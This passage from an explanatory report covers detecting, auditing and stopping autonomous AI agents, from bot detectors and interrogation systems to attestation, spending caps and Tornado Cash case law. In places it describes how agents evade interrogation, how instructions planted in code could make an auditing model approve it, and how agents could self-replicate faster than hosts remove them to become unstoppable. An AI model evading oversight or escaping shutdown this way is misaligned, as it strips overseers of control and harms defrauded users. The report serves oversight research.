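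*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether volunteer administrators could train their own bot detectors. The study used 219,577 public posts collected from 50 Mastodon servers between March and June 2023. Self-declared bot accounts wrote 19.4% of the posts. Thirteen of the servers prohibited bots, but posts by bot accounts appeared on all 50.

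For each server, the researchers trained a small language model on 128 labelled posts, about as many as they thought a volunteer could label. These local models averaged a macro-F1 score of 0.69 at recognizing posts by bots.

An F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged posts that really come from bots, and recall (*R*), the share of bot posts that the model flags. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 1 for a perfect model and low if either measure is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for bot posts and the F1 score for human posts, so it is low for models that ignore the smaller group. If bots write 19.4% of posts, a model that calls every post human is right about 81% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.45. A model that scores 0.69 is clearly better than that, but still far from dependable.

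Zia and colleagues then introduced FedMod, a collaborative method in which each server looks for similar servers and exchanges the numerical settings its model has learned, without sharing its labelled posts. This raised the average macro-F1 to 0.73.

Both scores probably overstate how well such models would detect an agent that poses as a person. The labels came from Mastodon's automated-account flag, so the models learned to recognize declared bots, and any undeclared bot in the data counted as human. The researchers also divided the data by post, not by account. Posts from the same bot could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by recognizing that bot's habits. And the posts date from early 2023, before agents built on language models were common.

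### What a good detector does to 1,000 sign-ups

Even a much better detector would reject many real people if most applicants are human. Suppose a server receives 1,000 sign-ups and uses a detector that judges 90% of bots and 90% of people correctly. The results depend on how many of the applicants are bots:

| Bots among the 1,000 | Bots rejected | People rejected | People as a share of all rejections | Bots admitted |
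|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% | 5 |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% | 20 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 1% | 90 |

With 50 bots, about two out of three rejected applicants are people, because there are many more people than bots to misjudge. With 900 bots, as might happen during a flood of automated sign-ups, few people are rejected, but half of the 180 new members are bots. The administrator doesn't know which row applies, because counting the bots is what the detector is for.

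A server could reject only applicants whom two different detectors both flag. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, they would both flag 81% of bots and 1% of people, so in the first row about 10 people would be wrongly rejected instead of 95. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since both detectors may flag a person for the same stiff writing.

### Questioning an agent about its purpose

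Knowing that an account is automated doesn't reveal what it is for. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang et al., 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a system that questions an agent to find out whether it has a hidden purpose. The five possibilities it covers are honest participation, subtle promotion, pushing a political or ideological narrative, extracting information from others, and spam.

Bot-Mod first estimates the probability of each possible purpose from the agent's post. It then asks the agent up to three questions. One is about how the agent came to write the post, and another is a request for details that a moderator can check. In the third, Bot-Mod confidently states that the agent serves some outside goal and invites it to object, a technique borrowed from human interrogation.

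The moderator's language model doesn't judge whether an answer sounds honest. Instead, it plays an agent with each of the five purposes in turn and calculates how likely that agent would be to give the same answer, word for word. Bot-Mod updates the probability of each purpose *t* with the rule

new probability of *t* ∝ old probability of *t* × exp(*β*(*s*ₜ − *b*ₜ))

Here *s*ₜ is the average log-probability of the pieces of the answer under purpose *t*, and *b*ₜ is the usual value for answers to that type of question. The weight *β* was set to 15.4 using training data. Suppose the only possible purposes are honest participation, with a starting probability of 70%, and promotion, with 30%. If *s*ₜ − *b*ₜ is 0.1 higher for promotion, the odds of promotion rise by a factor of about 4.7, and its probability becomes 67%. Bot-Mod stops questioning early if the probability that the agent is malicious,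 or that it is not, reaches 98%.

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested the system on simulated agents modelled on Moltbook communities. Some communities had also appeared in the training data, and others were new:

| | Familiar communities | New communities |
|---|---|---|
| Composite F1 | 0.736 | 0.684 |
| Composite F1 without any questions | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| Malicious agents caught | 67.2% | 58.2% |
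| Benign agents wrongly flagged | 9.1% | 7.0% |

The composite score depends mainly on how well the system separates malicious from benign agents, and partly on whether it names the right malicious purpose. It clearly helps to ask questions, but Bot-Mod still missed a third or more of the malicious agents. The last row gives the error rate for benign agents, so it doesn't show how often the system would accuse a person.

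When the researchers added a sentence telling malicious agents to act benign if a moderator questioned them, Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them than before (70.6% and 62.6%). A language model that judged the agents directly from their answers to the same kinds of question caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer under this attack. Real operators may find better ways to evade detection, though. The simulated agents also ran on three small open models, one of which served as the moderator too.

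The tip-posting agent would be a hard case for Bot-Mod. If its operator told it to promote tokens covertly, that is close to the "subtle promotion" Bot-Mod looks for. But if the operator only told it to make a profit, and the model devised the scheme itself, the instructions contain no hidden purpose to find. Al-Lawati and colleagues leave harm from benign instructions to future work. The method also requires the agent to answer the moderator's questions. A Mastodon server could make this a condition of keeping an account, but nobody can impose it across Nostr, and an operator could type the answers by hand. The method is also expensive for volunteers, since each post requires about 18 calls to the moderator's model.

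### What a ledger reveals

Blockchain records are better evidence of what an agent did with money than its posts are. Anyone can read them, and the agent's operator can't quietly change them later. A follower who knows the tip-posting agent's address can compare its trades with its posts. If the agent bought a token on Monday, recommended it on Tuesday and sold it on Wednesday, that might be a coincidence, but the same sequence with ten tokens would be strong evidence of a scheme.

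The ledger wouldn't show whose scheme it was. As with the investment agents, it also doesn't show why the wallet made a trade or whether a person ordered it. Reputation registries add other people's ratings but no record of the agent's instructions. The agent could also trade from a second wallet that nobody has connected to it. Some blockchains conceal much more, such as Zcash, which lets users hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment.

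Some projects also record on a blockchain what a model was asked and what it answered. Allen and colleagues consider these records much weaker evidence than they appear to be. An entry stating that a certain model gave a certain answer doesn't prove that the model ever ran, because whoever wrote the entry could have made it up. The blockchain ensures only that nobody changes the entry afterwards.

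### The operator's log

A complete log of the harness would come closest to explaining the trades. It would contain the operator's instructions, the model's input and output at each step, and every tool call. With it, an investigator could see whether the operator had asked for the scheme. But the operator usually controls the log and can edit it before sharing it. For example, nobody could check what MJ Rathbun's operator said about that agent's instructions.

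The operator could publish a hash of the log every day. Changing a single letter of the log would produce a different hash, so anyone checking the log in a dispute months later could tell that it had been edited. The hash wouldn't reveal an awkward message that the operator left out before calculating it.

Rerunning the agent from its log may not show whether the log is accurate either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. The log could therefore be accurate even if the agent recommends a different token the second time.

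### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence about a program without requiring them to trust its operator. The program has to run in a TEE, the protected part of a processor. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the usual procedure, which works like this for an agent:

1. As the agent's code loads, the TEE calculates a hash of it.
2. The TEE puts the hash in a report. The program can add data of its own, such as the public key with which it signs posts.
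3. The TEE signs the report with a key that is tied to the hardware.
4. A follower, or a service acting for followers, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and makes sure that the manufacturer hasn't revoked them.
5. The follower compares the hash in the report with the hash of the program they expect.

The last step is the difficult one, because the follower has to know the expected hash and what the program behind it does. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical program, the follower can build it and calculate the hash. They can also read the code or have someone else read it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes this for services that pass messages between users and language models. In the proposed design, the trusted code is small enough for one user, or that user's coding agent, to inspect. A public log of approved versions would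 also make it hard for an operator to give one customer a different program.

If the code is secret, the follower has to get the expected hash from the developer. Allen and colleagues note in their survey for IC3 that an agent with private code can then prove that the code ran correctly, but not that it is trustworthy. For example, a developer who wrote a fraudulent agent could still truthfully attest that it ran as written.

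Open code only partly explains an agent's behaviour, because much of that behaviour comes from the language model. A follower could confirm that the harness has no hidden instructions and still not know which token the model will recommend tomorrow. According to Allen and colleagues, even someone with all of a model's numerical weights has no generally effective way to detect a backdoor trained into it. If the harness calls a commercial model over the internet, that model runs outside the TEE.

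The hash may also miss later changes, because basic attestation records the program only as it was at launch. Imamura describes additional systems that measure files as a machine opens them. Without these, an agent could load new instructions or a new "skill" after launch and the hash would stay the same.

In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers with physical access to a machine used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between its processor and memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, which can be used to forge the reports. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat, such as a large cloud company with guarded data centres. A decentralized compute market offers much weaker protection because the machine may belong to an anonymous stranger or to the agent's own operator.

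### Why zero-knowledge proofs don't fill the gap

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A borrower could prove that their credit score is above 700 without revealing the score. In principle, an operator could use such a proof to show that secret code has some desirable property, and the proof would depend on mathematics instead of trust in a processor's manufacturer.

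Allen and colleagues give two reasons why such a proof isn't enough for agents. It applies to a fixed piece of code and doesn't show that the agent someone is dealing with runs that code. The properties people care about are also hard to express mathematically. It might be possible to express "this program never spends more than $100 a day", but "this program has no backdoor" would have to rule out countless tricks that nobody has listed.

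Another kind of proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. That would connect the proof to what the agent does, at least for its model, but it takes a lot of computing. In one benchmark that Allen and colleagues cite, proving a single result from a network with 18 million parameters took about a minute, and even a small modern language model has several billion. By comparison, running a model with 8 billion parameters inside a TEE slowed it by less than 7%. Newer proof systems can handle language models, but Allen and colleagues still consider these systems early-stage. A proof that a certain model recommended a token also doesn't show that the recommendation was honest.

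### Letting a model audit secret code

Allen and colleagues instead favour combining attestation with an automated audit. The developer puts the agent's secret code into a TEE, where a language model checks it for backdoors, known vulnerabilities and unsafe components. The TEE then signs the model's score together with a hash of the code. When the agent later attests that it is running code with the same hash, followers can tell that the score applies to it without seeing the code.

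The survey bases this proposal on *πCreds* (2026), which shares five of its seven authors with the survey, so the endorsement isn't independent. *πCreds* uses language models inside TEEs to certify claims about private documents more generally. It warns that people can choose or arrange their documents so that a certificate is technically valid but misleading.

Auditors prefer to read source code, but the computer runs a program built from it, and the two have different hashes. Imamura's design links the two by having one TEE audit the source code and another build the program from it. Each TEE signs a certificate containing the hash of the source code, and the second certificate also contains the hash of the program, so a follower can connect the running agent to the audit. Anyone must be able to inspect the auditing and building tools, or followers would have to trust another secret program.

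So far, Imamura has built only part of this. The prototype checked the syntax of Python programs and scanned them with Bandit, a conventional tool that searches for known security problems. It produced a signed result, but it didn't use a language model as the auditor or test a complete AI agent.

A dishonest developer could also run many audits and publish only the best result. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that the people relying on the audit specify in advance the tests they require. This prevents the developer from choosing an easy test, but a developer who knows the test can keep rewriting the code until it passes. Allen and colleagues list the reliability of such audits against deliberately deceptive code as an open research question.

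The code might even contain instructions for the auditing model to approve it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which has an AI agent conduct audits inside a TEE, makes this somewhat harder by fixing a hash of the files at the start, so the developer has to plant any such instructions before seeing the auditor's questions. The paper also notes that TEEs can leak information, for example through the time a model takes to produce each word, so an audit may not keep the code completely secret.

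### Sealed execution and oversight

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects an agent from the owner of the machine, who might otherwise copy its private keys and take its money. It also keeps out moderators, investigators and followers who have been cheated, because it blocks access regardless of purpose. If it had a general way in for investigators, thieves could try to use it too.

The operator can reduce this conflict when writing the harness, since a TEE can keep most data secret and still release selected information to selected people. For example, the tip-posting agent's harness could publish each instruction and trade a week late. Rivals couldn't copy its strategy in time, but followers could check whether it had sold the tokens it was recommending. If the harness code were public, attestation would show that it included the logging function, and the operator couldn't edit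 entries as easily as in an ordinary log.

Such a log could still have gaps. Allen and colleagues warn that whoever runs the machine may be able to interrupt a TEE and restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases everything the agent has recorded since. Several machines can prevent this by keeping track of the latest state together, or the agent can use a blockchain, though doing so correctly may slow the agent down considerably.

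Operators with something to hide have no reason to add a log. Servers, exchanges or apps could refuse agents without one, but they would have to decide who may read the logs and how soon. Immediate access would help an investigator most, but it would also let a dishonest reader trade ahead of the agent.

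## Who can restrict or stop a running agent?

Most agents depend on at least one company or person who can cut them off, even if their operator can't or won't. Companies have used some of these powers on a large scale, especially by freezing digital dollars. But withdrawing a service stops an agent only if the agent can't replace it, and one with decentralized computing, its own keys and several kinds of money may find a replacement quickly. Operators can also set limits on an agent in advance, though a dishonest operator has little reason to.

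### The case that nobody can stop some agents

In February 2026, Hu and Rong argued in *Sovereign Agents* that an agent can reach a point where no single party can end it. This could happen if its program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on decentralized computers, it alone holds its keys, and its money is on a blockchain. They call this sovereignty, meaning only that no single party can override the agent.

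How difficult it is to restrict or stop an agent depends on its **infrastructural hardness**, meaning how well its underlying technical systems resist collapse or one party's attempt to intervene. Hardness is greater if many independent computers run the code, if only the agent has the keys, and if changes to the underlying protocol need wide agreement. It is also greater if nobody can alter the agent's code after launch, if earlier choices make later changes difficult, and if the agent has enough money to survive the loss of a supplier. Hu and Rong give no way to measure or combine these properties, so the concept is useful for comparing agents but not for determining when one becomes unstoppable.

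They add that everyone who supplies a layer of this system has grounds to disclaim responsibility for what runs on it. Cable companies carry data regardless of its content. Validators, the nodes that approve new blockchain entries, would break the protocol's rules if they refused particular transactions. The owner of a machine can't see what its TEE is running, and the TEE's manufacturer can't access it remotely. Nobody can sue the agent itself, even though it makes the decisions.

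This argument explains why victims may have no one to hold accountable for the harm, but it doesn't show that nobody can stop the agent. A machine's owner can switch it off even if they can't read the program running on it. Hu and Rong say an agent remains vulnerable to failures at any layer, so even one with perfectly protected keys stops if its only host shuts down. They also acknowledge that several parties might achieve together what none could alone.

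In their survey for IC3, Allen and colleagues use a stricter term, **unstoppable autonomous agents**, for autonomous agents that no party or group of parties can shut down. Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary services might escape its restrictions and copy itself. Allen and colleagues also ask how anyone could detect such agents and shut them down.

### What an agent needs to keep running

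The tip-posting agent needs a model, a computer, money, working keys and code, and an audience. Different people can withdraw each of these:

| The agent needs | Who can withdraw it | When that doesn't stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The model company or a reseller | It switches to another company or runs a downloaded model |
| Computing power | The cloud company or the machine's owner | Another copy is already running elsewhere |
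| Money | A stablecoin issuer, an exchange, or whoever pays the bills | It has other funds, or someone sends it more |
| Keys and code | Whoever can replace the keys, change the code or override the blockchain | Nobody kept that power |
| Public accounts | The social platform or server | It opens a new account or posts through Nostr |

**Model.** The company behind a commercial model can close the operator's account or slow down the agent's requests. *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists account suspensions, throttling and policy changes among the risks to deployed agents, but names no agent that a model company has cut off. If the agent buys access through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models and accepts cryptocurrency, the reseller can also refuse to serve it. MJ Rathbun's operator made detection harder by dividing the agent's requests among several companies.

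Nobody can withdraw a model that the operator has already downloaded. But large models need expensive processors, so an agent that no longer depends on a model company may depend more on whoever rents out the hardware.

**Computing power.** Shutting down the machine stops an agent that has only one copy, however much money is in its wallet. On a decentralized compute market, it is hard to know which machine to shut down because sellers can't see inside the trusted execution environments (TEEs) they rent out. An investigator might still trace the agent's rent payments on the blockchain to the seller's wallet and ask the seller to end the job. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests that providers could also look for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power.

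An agent that copies itself can survive if it starts new copies faster than hosts shut them down. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average. If hosts find and remove a copy after 5 days on average, the expected number of copies halves about every week. If removal takes 20 days, the number doubles about every two weeks. Hosts therefore don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they find and remove copies quickly enough.

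Allen and colleagues reported in August 2026 that models had copied themselves on a single machine but could not yet complete every step of copying themselves onto outside servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* found only limited evidence in April that agents could support themselves financially for long. Models are improving so fast that neither result is a safe basis for long-term policy.

### Cutting off the money

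An agent can fund itself if its expected income covers its costs, including the model, servers, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, most decentralized agents depend on a single source of income, usually issuing their own meme-coins, so a change in one platform's policy can ruin them.

But an agent with savings can run for a while without earning anything. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, $50,000 could pay for the model for more than five and a half years. To stop such an agent through its finances, someone has to block the money it already has.

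Stablecoin issuers can often restrict or stop an agent by freezing its funds. Allen and colleagues report that new systems for automatic payments between agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, because their value is predictable. The two main ones are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the USDT smart contract lets Tether blacklist an address so the holder can't move the USDT there, take the address off the blacklist, or permanently destroy the tokens. Tether doesn't need the holder's private key for any of this, so self-custody doesn't prevent it.

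Tether uses these powers often. In 2025 it blacklisted 4,163 addresses on Ethereum and Tron and froze about $1.26 billion, according to BlockSec figures reported by Unlock Blockchain (2026). In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses that the US government had helped identify, bringing its total since it began to $4.4 billion, according to FXStreet (2026).

The largest test came at the end of October 2026, when North Korean hackers stole billions of dollars from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Binance turned to Tether and Circle for help (Weeks and Kharif, *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, 2026). The two companies froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm (Chowdhary, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, 2026). Circle froze $823 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion (Chowdhary, *How Circle and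 Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, 2026).

The thieves were people, but a blacklist works the same way on an agent's address. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-generated news report, attributes to the analysis company Elliptic an estimate that about 44% of the stolen $6.43 billion had been frozen by 5 November, which leaves about $3.6 billion unfrozen. Issuers can freeze only their own tokens, and Bitcoin and Ethereum's own currency, ether, have no issuer that can freeze them. An agent that converts its stablecoins to ether before anyone reports it avoids this kind of freeze.

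An issuer may also never learn of small frauds. BlockSec names law enforcement requests as the most common reason for a freeze, so a follower who lost $400 to the tip-posting agent would first have to get the police to take up the case. The 2025 figures average about $300,000 frozen per address, though a few very large freezes probably raise the average.

Freezes can also affect innocent people. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that some of the wallets the companies froze did not belong to the hackers. Freezing is useful against an agent because it is fast, but that speed leaves little time to check who owns the money. According to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* by EMM Legal, a law firm that advises people on challenging freezes, only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever come off Tether's list, and Tether permanently destroyed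 more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. The low reversal rate could also mean that most freezes were justified.

An agent that runs out of money may also recover. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design paper, argues that such an agent "only goes bankrupt", because anyone can send it a little money and restart it. Restarting it requires a surviving record of the agent and a host willing to run it again. Recovery is most plausible when the agent's essential data is on a blockchain, and least plausible when its only copy was on a rented server that the host has since wiped.

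### Keys, code and public accounts

An operator who has a copy of the agent's private key can still move its money, but the operator won't have a copy if the agent generated the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The agent's code may also be impossible for anyone to change or shut down, as with Tornado Cash's contracts.

Some developers deliberately give up control. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent with part of its program on a public blockchain. On 2 August 2026, the developers irreversibly removed the authority to change that part, so neither they nor the agent's host can alter its rules. But the design doesn't identify a human operator, and an operator who has the key can still act as the agent, so fixed rules don't prove that an agent is independent. The agent also still needs electricity and a working computer.

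A small group with emergency powers may be able to override the blockchain itself. In the Binance case, according to Basis Desk, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the thieves' private key. This is a serious exception to Hu and Rong's claim that a blockchain can't treat transactions differently according to who makes them. Such a council could also take honest users' money, so anyone running an agent on a network with such a council has to trust its judgement and restraint.

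Public accounts are easier to remove. Hu and Rong call X a single point of failure for Truth Terminal, and smaller platforms have reportedly suspended accounts such as Andy's and Amebo's.

A suspension would hurt the tip-posting agent more than a freeze, because its operator can trade from another wallet but can't easily replace its audience.

An agent could plausibly be unstoppable only if it had a downloaded model, sealed keys and funds that no issuer can freeze, and could start new copies before its hosts shut down the old ones. Spore.fun's agents come closer than most, but they run in one company's cloud. *Self-Sovereign Agent* replies to sceptics that centralized control affects how common such agents are, not whether they can exist. That is a fair answer to the claim that they are impossible, but if model companies, hosts, issuers and platforms can make them rare and short of money,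 these companies can still prevent much of the harm.

### Limits set in advance

Operators can reduce the damage before they need anyone's help, which matters especially on a blockchain because payments there are final. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a blockchain's private key with the access keys that ordinary online services issue. A service can restrict what its key allows and revoke it later, but a private key gives complete control of the money to anyone who has it, including a thief who tricks the agent into revealing it.

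A **smart account** solves part of this problem. It is a smart contract that holds the money and checks every payment request against rules the owner has chosen. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, describe the main standard for such accounts on Ethereum, ERC-4337. With a suitable account, a payment goes through these steps:

1. The owner gives the agent a separate key with limited powers, such as a spending limit and an expiry date.
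2. The agent signs a request with that key.
3. A service called a bundler collects requests from many users and submits them to the blockchain together.
4. The smart account checks the request and makes the payment only if it satisfies the rules.

The rules can include a spending cap, a limit on how many payments the agent can make in a given time, and a list of approved recipients, such as the company that rents out the agent's server. If criminals hijacked the agent, the list would prevent them from sending the money directly to themselves. They might still make the agent buy a worthless token from them on an approved exchange, so a trading agent also needs a list of permitted tokens.

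The account enforces these limits whatever the model writes, but only if the agent doesn't also have the owner's key. There are practical obstacles too. Creating a basic smart account takes about 18 times as much paid computation on Ethereum as an ordinary transfer. A newer standard, EIP-7702, lets people add contract code to an account they already have, but researchers have found that combining it with ERC-4337 allows attacks that neither allows alone. Xia and colleagues found 13 standards specifically for AI agents, of which only two were final.

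Suppose the tip-posting agent's wallet contains $50,000 and criminals take control of the agent. If the owner has set a cap of $100 a day and needs three days to notice, the loss is at most

$100 × 3 = $300

The result depends on exactly what the cap covers and how quickly the owner reacts:

| Limit | Time until the owner stops the agent | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | $50,000 |
| $100 per payment, any number of payments | Three days | $50,000, in 500 payments |
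| $100 per payment, ten payments a day | Three days | $3,000 |
| $100 a day | Three days | $300 |
| $100 a day | One day | $100 |

A cap on single payments is therefore nearly useless without a rate limit. If a daily cap resets at midnight, the loss over 72 hours can reach $400, because that period can include parts of four calendar days. Many tokens also let a holder authorize someone else to withdraw an amount later, so the account has to count those authorizations as spending.

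The calculation covers only the money in the wallet. The tip-posting agent's followers lose money by buying tokens with their own money, which the agent's cap doesn't limit. A hundred dollars a day may be enough to move the price of a thinly traded token. An operator who runs 500 agents with the same cap can spend $50,000 a day.

### Controls that react

A **circuit breaker** automatically suspends an agent's permissions if the agent suddenly spends much faster than usual or departs from its declared behaviour. Allen and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges halting trading during extreme price swings. They consider such controls necessary because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm.

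The tip-posting agent might normally spend $20 a day, with a breaker in its smart account that suspends it before its spending in any hour can exceed $50. Criminals who tried to take the money quickly would get at most $50, but they could avoid triggering the breaker by taking $40 an hour up to the daily cap, and would get the full $300 in three days. The two controls work best together because the breaker limits fast theft and the cap limits slow theft. However, a breaker might also suspend an honest trading agent during a crash, just when it needs to sell.

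A **pause key** lets a person manually stop the agent's payments or trades. People can recognize problems that no one thought to write a rule for, but they aren't always awake to respond. The agent's developer has to include the pause function in the code before launch, and someone trustworthy has to hold the key, since a thief or blackmailer could use it to shut down a useful service. Pausing the smart account doesn't stop the agent from posting. Stopping its posts requires a switch in the harness or control of the agent's computer.

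**Forfeited deposits**, a penalty that blockchain developers call slashing, make misconduct more expensive but don't stop the agent. The penalty is easy to automate for a rule that a program can check, such as a ban on signing two contradictory messages, but not for a ban on misleading investment tips.

### A 21-day trial with real money

The best evidence on such controls comes from a trial reported in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for DXRG, which organized the trial, so they were assessing their own system. Participants put ether into 3,505 smart-contract vaults on the Base network, each with its own trading agent. For 21 days the agents chose among 12 meme-coins, and participants could not pick individual trades. The agents called the model 7.5 million times, took roughly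 300,000 actions on the blockchain and traded about $20 million.

The vaults' contracts let an agent's key swap tokens, but not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or use other contracts. Separate software rejected trades that exceeded the owner's maximum size, involved a token not on the list, or risked too poor a price. Owners could pause the agent, withdraw uninvested money, or order an emergency sale.

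Other controls existed only as text in the model's instructions. Owners used five sliders to set preferences such as how often to trade and how much risk to take, and they could add a strategy in their own words. These preferences influenced the agents. Agents with the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether at a time, and those with the highest spent about 95%.

Tests before the launch showed why text alone isn't a dependable limit:

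- In 57% of decisions to sell, the agents cited rules that didn't exist. Rewording the instructions reduced this to 3%.
- When the instructions included numbers meant as loose guidance on when to wait, the agents treated them as strict targets. Agents on the most active setting then traded less than those on the middle one.
- Moving a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of explanations that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

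An agent could misread a spending cap in its instructions in the same way, but not a cap in the vault's contract. The trial's most quoted result, reported by Barton and colleagues, is that 99.9% of valid trades settled successfully, but this counts only trades that had already passed the checks. It doesn't show how often agents tried something forbidden, or whether their trades were sensible. Every agent had the same protections, so the trial also can't show how much money the limits saved.

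The trial also showed a danger that limits on individual agents don't address. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. They hadn't communicated, but they used the same model and saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more attractive to the next agent. In the largest wave of selling, 438 sales came a median of 9.5 seconds apart. Each agent could stay within its own limits while the group moved the price sharply, and no owner could react fast enough with a pause button. A market-wide circuit breaker might help, but only the market's operators could install it.

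### Who would choose these controls?

The owner of the money has the best reason to set caps, rate limits and approved recipients, which protect against a model's mistakes and theft but make the agent somewhat less flexible. The developer has to build any pause key into the agent's code. Few operators would lock up money without getting something in return, so deposits depend on a marketplace, exchange or app that requires one before it deals with an agent.

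A malicious operator would avoid all of these. The operator of the tip-posting agent wants it to spend freely when an opportunity comes up, and a deposit would put some of the profits at risk. A pause key would make it harder for the operator to tell a court that nobody could have intervened.

Services that an agent uses can require it to have certain controls. A smart account's rules are usually public, so an exchange could check that an agent has a spending cap before accepting its trades, and a compute seller could refuse agents without a pause key. This works only if the agent needs the service and can't get it elsewhere. Honest developers would also have to meet each service's requirements, while dishonest ones would look for a service with none.

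An operator who wants to profit from an agent may keep some control over it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three financial arrangements for an agent that copies itself: each copy could keep all it earns in an independent wallet, all copies could share one wallet with the developer, or each copy could have its own wallet and pay the developer a share of any surplus. The paper expects the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off the copies' funds by withdrawing the money, and a court can order this if it can find the developer. Independent wallets appeal more to someone who releases an agent as an experiment or out of conviction and doesn't expect to earn anything from it.

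## What happened when courts and regulators pursued blockchain software?

Lawyers and researchers use these cases as precedents for AI agents, although none of them involved one. The cases are relevant because they show what authorities can do about software that runs on many computers at once and that even its authors may be unable to change. Courts usually found someone to hold responsible, and US sanctions drove most users away from the best-known program for a while, but neither the rulings nor the sanctions stopped the code from running. The US government also lost a major case because it had treated code that no one could change as someone's property.

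### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides who paid whom, on the Ethereum blockchain. Developers including Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov uploaded it in 2019. Willett (2024) explains how it works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a smart contract that pools deposits of exactly that size, and receives a secret password. The user later uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. Anyone can connect the two wallets if only one person has used the pool, but with thousands of users it is very hard to tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal.

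The new wallet needs ether to pay the transaction fee for the withdrawal, but sending ether there first could reveal the wallet's owner. Users can choose to have a third party, called a relayer, pay the fee and deduct it from the withdrawal, along with a charge of its own.

In 2020 the developers gave up their power over the pools by making at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They then set up a DAO, whose members vote with a token called TORN. The DAO could change optional features, such as the register of relayers, but not the pools. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported that an attacker who took control of the DAO's votes in May 2023 could drain the tokens that voters had locked up, but could not access users' deposits in the mixer.

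People had honest reasons to use Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs in the Fifth Circuit case, used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. Criminals also used it, including the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization. When the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, it said the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen. The $7 billion was roughly all the money that had passed through the mixer, so it overstates the criminal share.

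### The sanctions and the Fifth Circuit's ruling

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. In November OFAC replaced that listing with one that included 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organized through its DAO.

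Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the sanctions. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the case turned on whether the unchangeable contracts were property. A district court in Texas sided with the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in November 2024. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the right to exclude others. After the developers gave up control of the contracts in 2020, nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

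The Treasury replied that its own regulations define property broadly enough to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett answered that everything on the regulations' list is something people can own. He also found that the pools were not ordinary contracts, which need parties who agree to something, and that they were closer to a tool than to a service that someone performs. The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, which can earn money for their owners, but the fees in the record came from the changeable register of relayers, not from the pools.

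This ruling is narrow. It interprets one word in one sanctions law, which Congress could amend. The court did not decide whether the DAO was an entity that OFAC could sanction, or consider what the developers owed anyone. It also distinguished changeable contracts, which developers can disconnect if they choose to comply.

That distinction creates an awkward incentive for developers to give up the power to fix a program, because keeping it may leave the program more exposed to sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) notes that some legislation instead requires a DAO's contracts to be changeable.

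The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and argued that this ended the case. The district court disagreed, and in April it declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Semenov, whom OFAC had sanctioned personally in 2023, stayed on the list when the software came off.

### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

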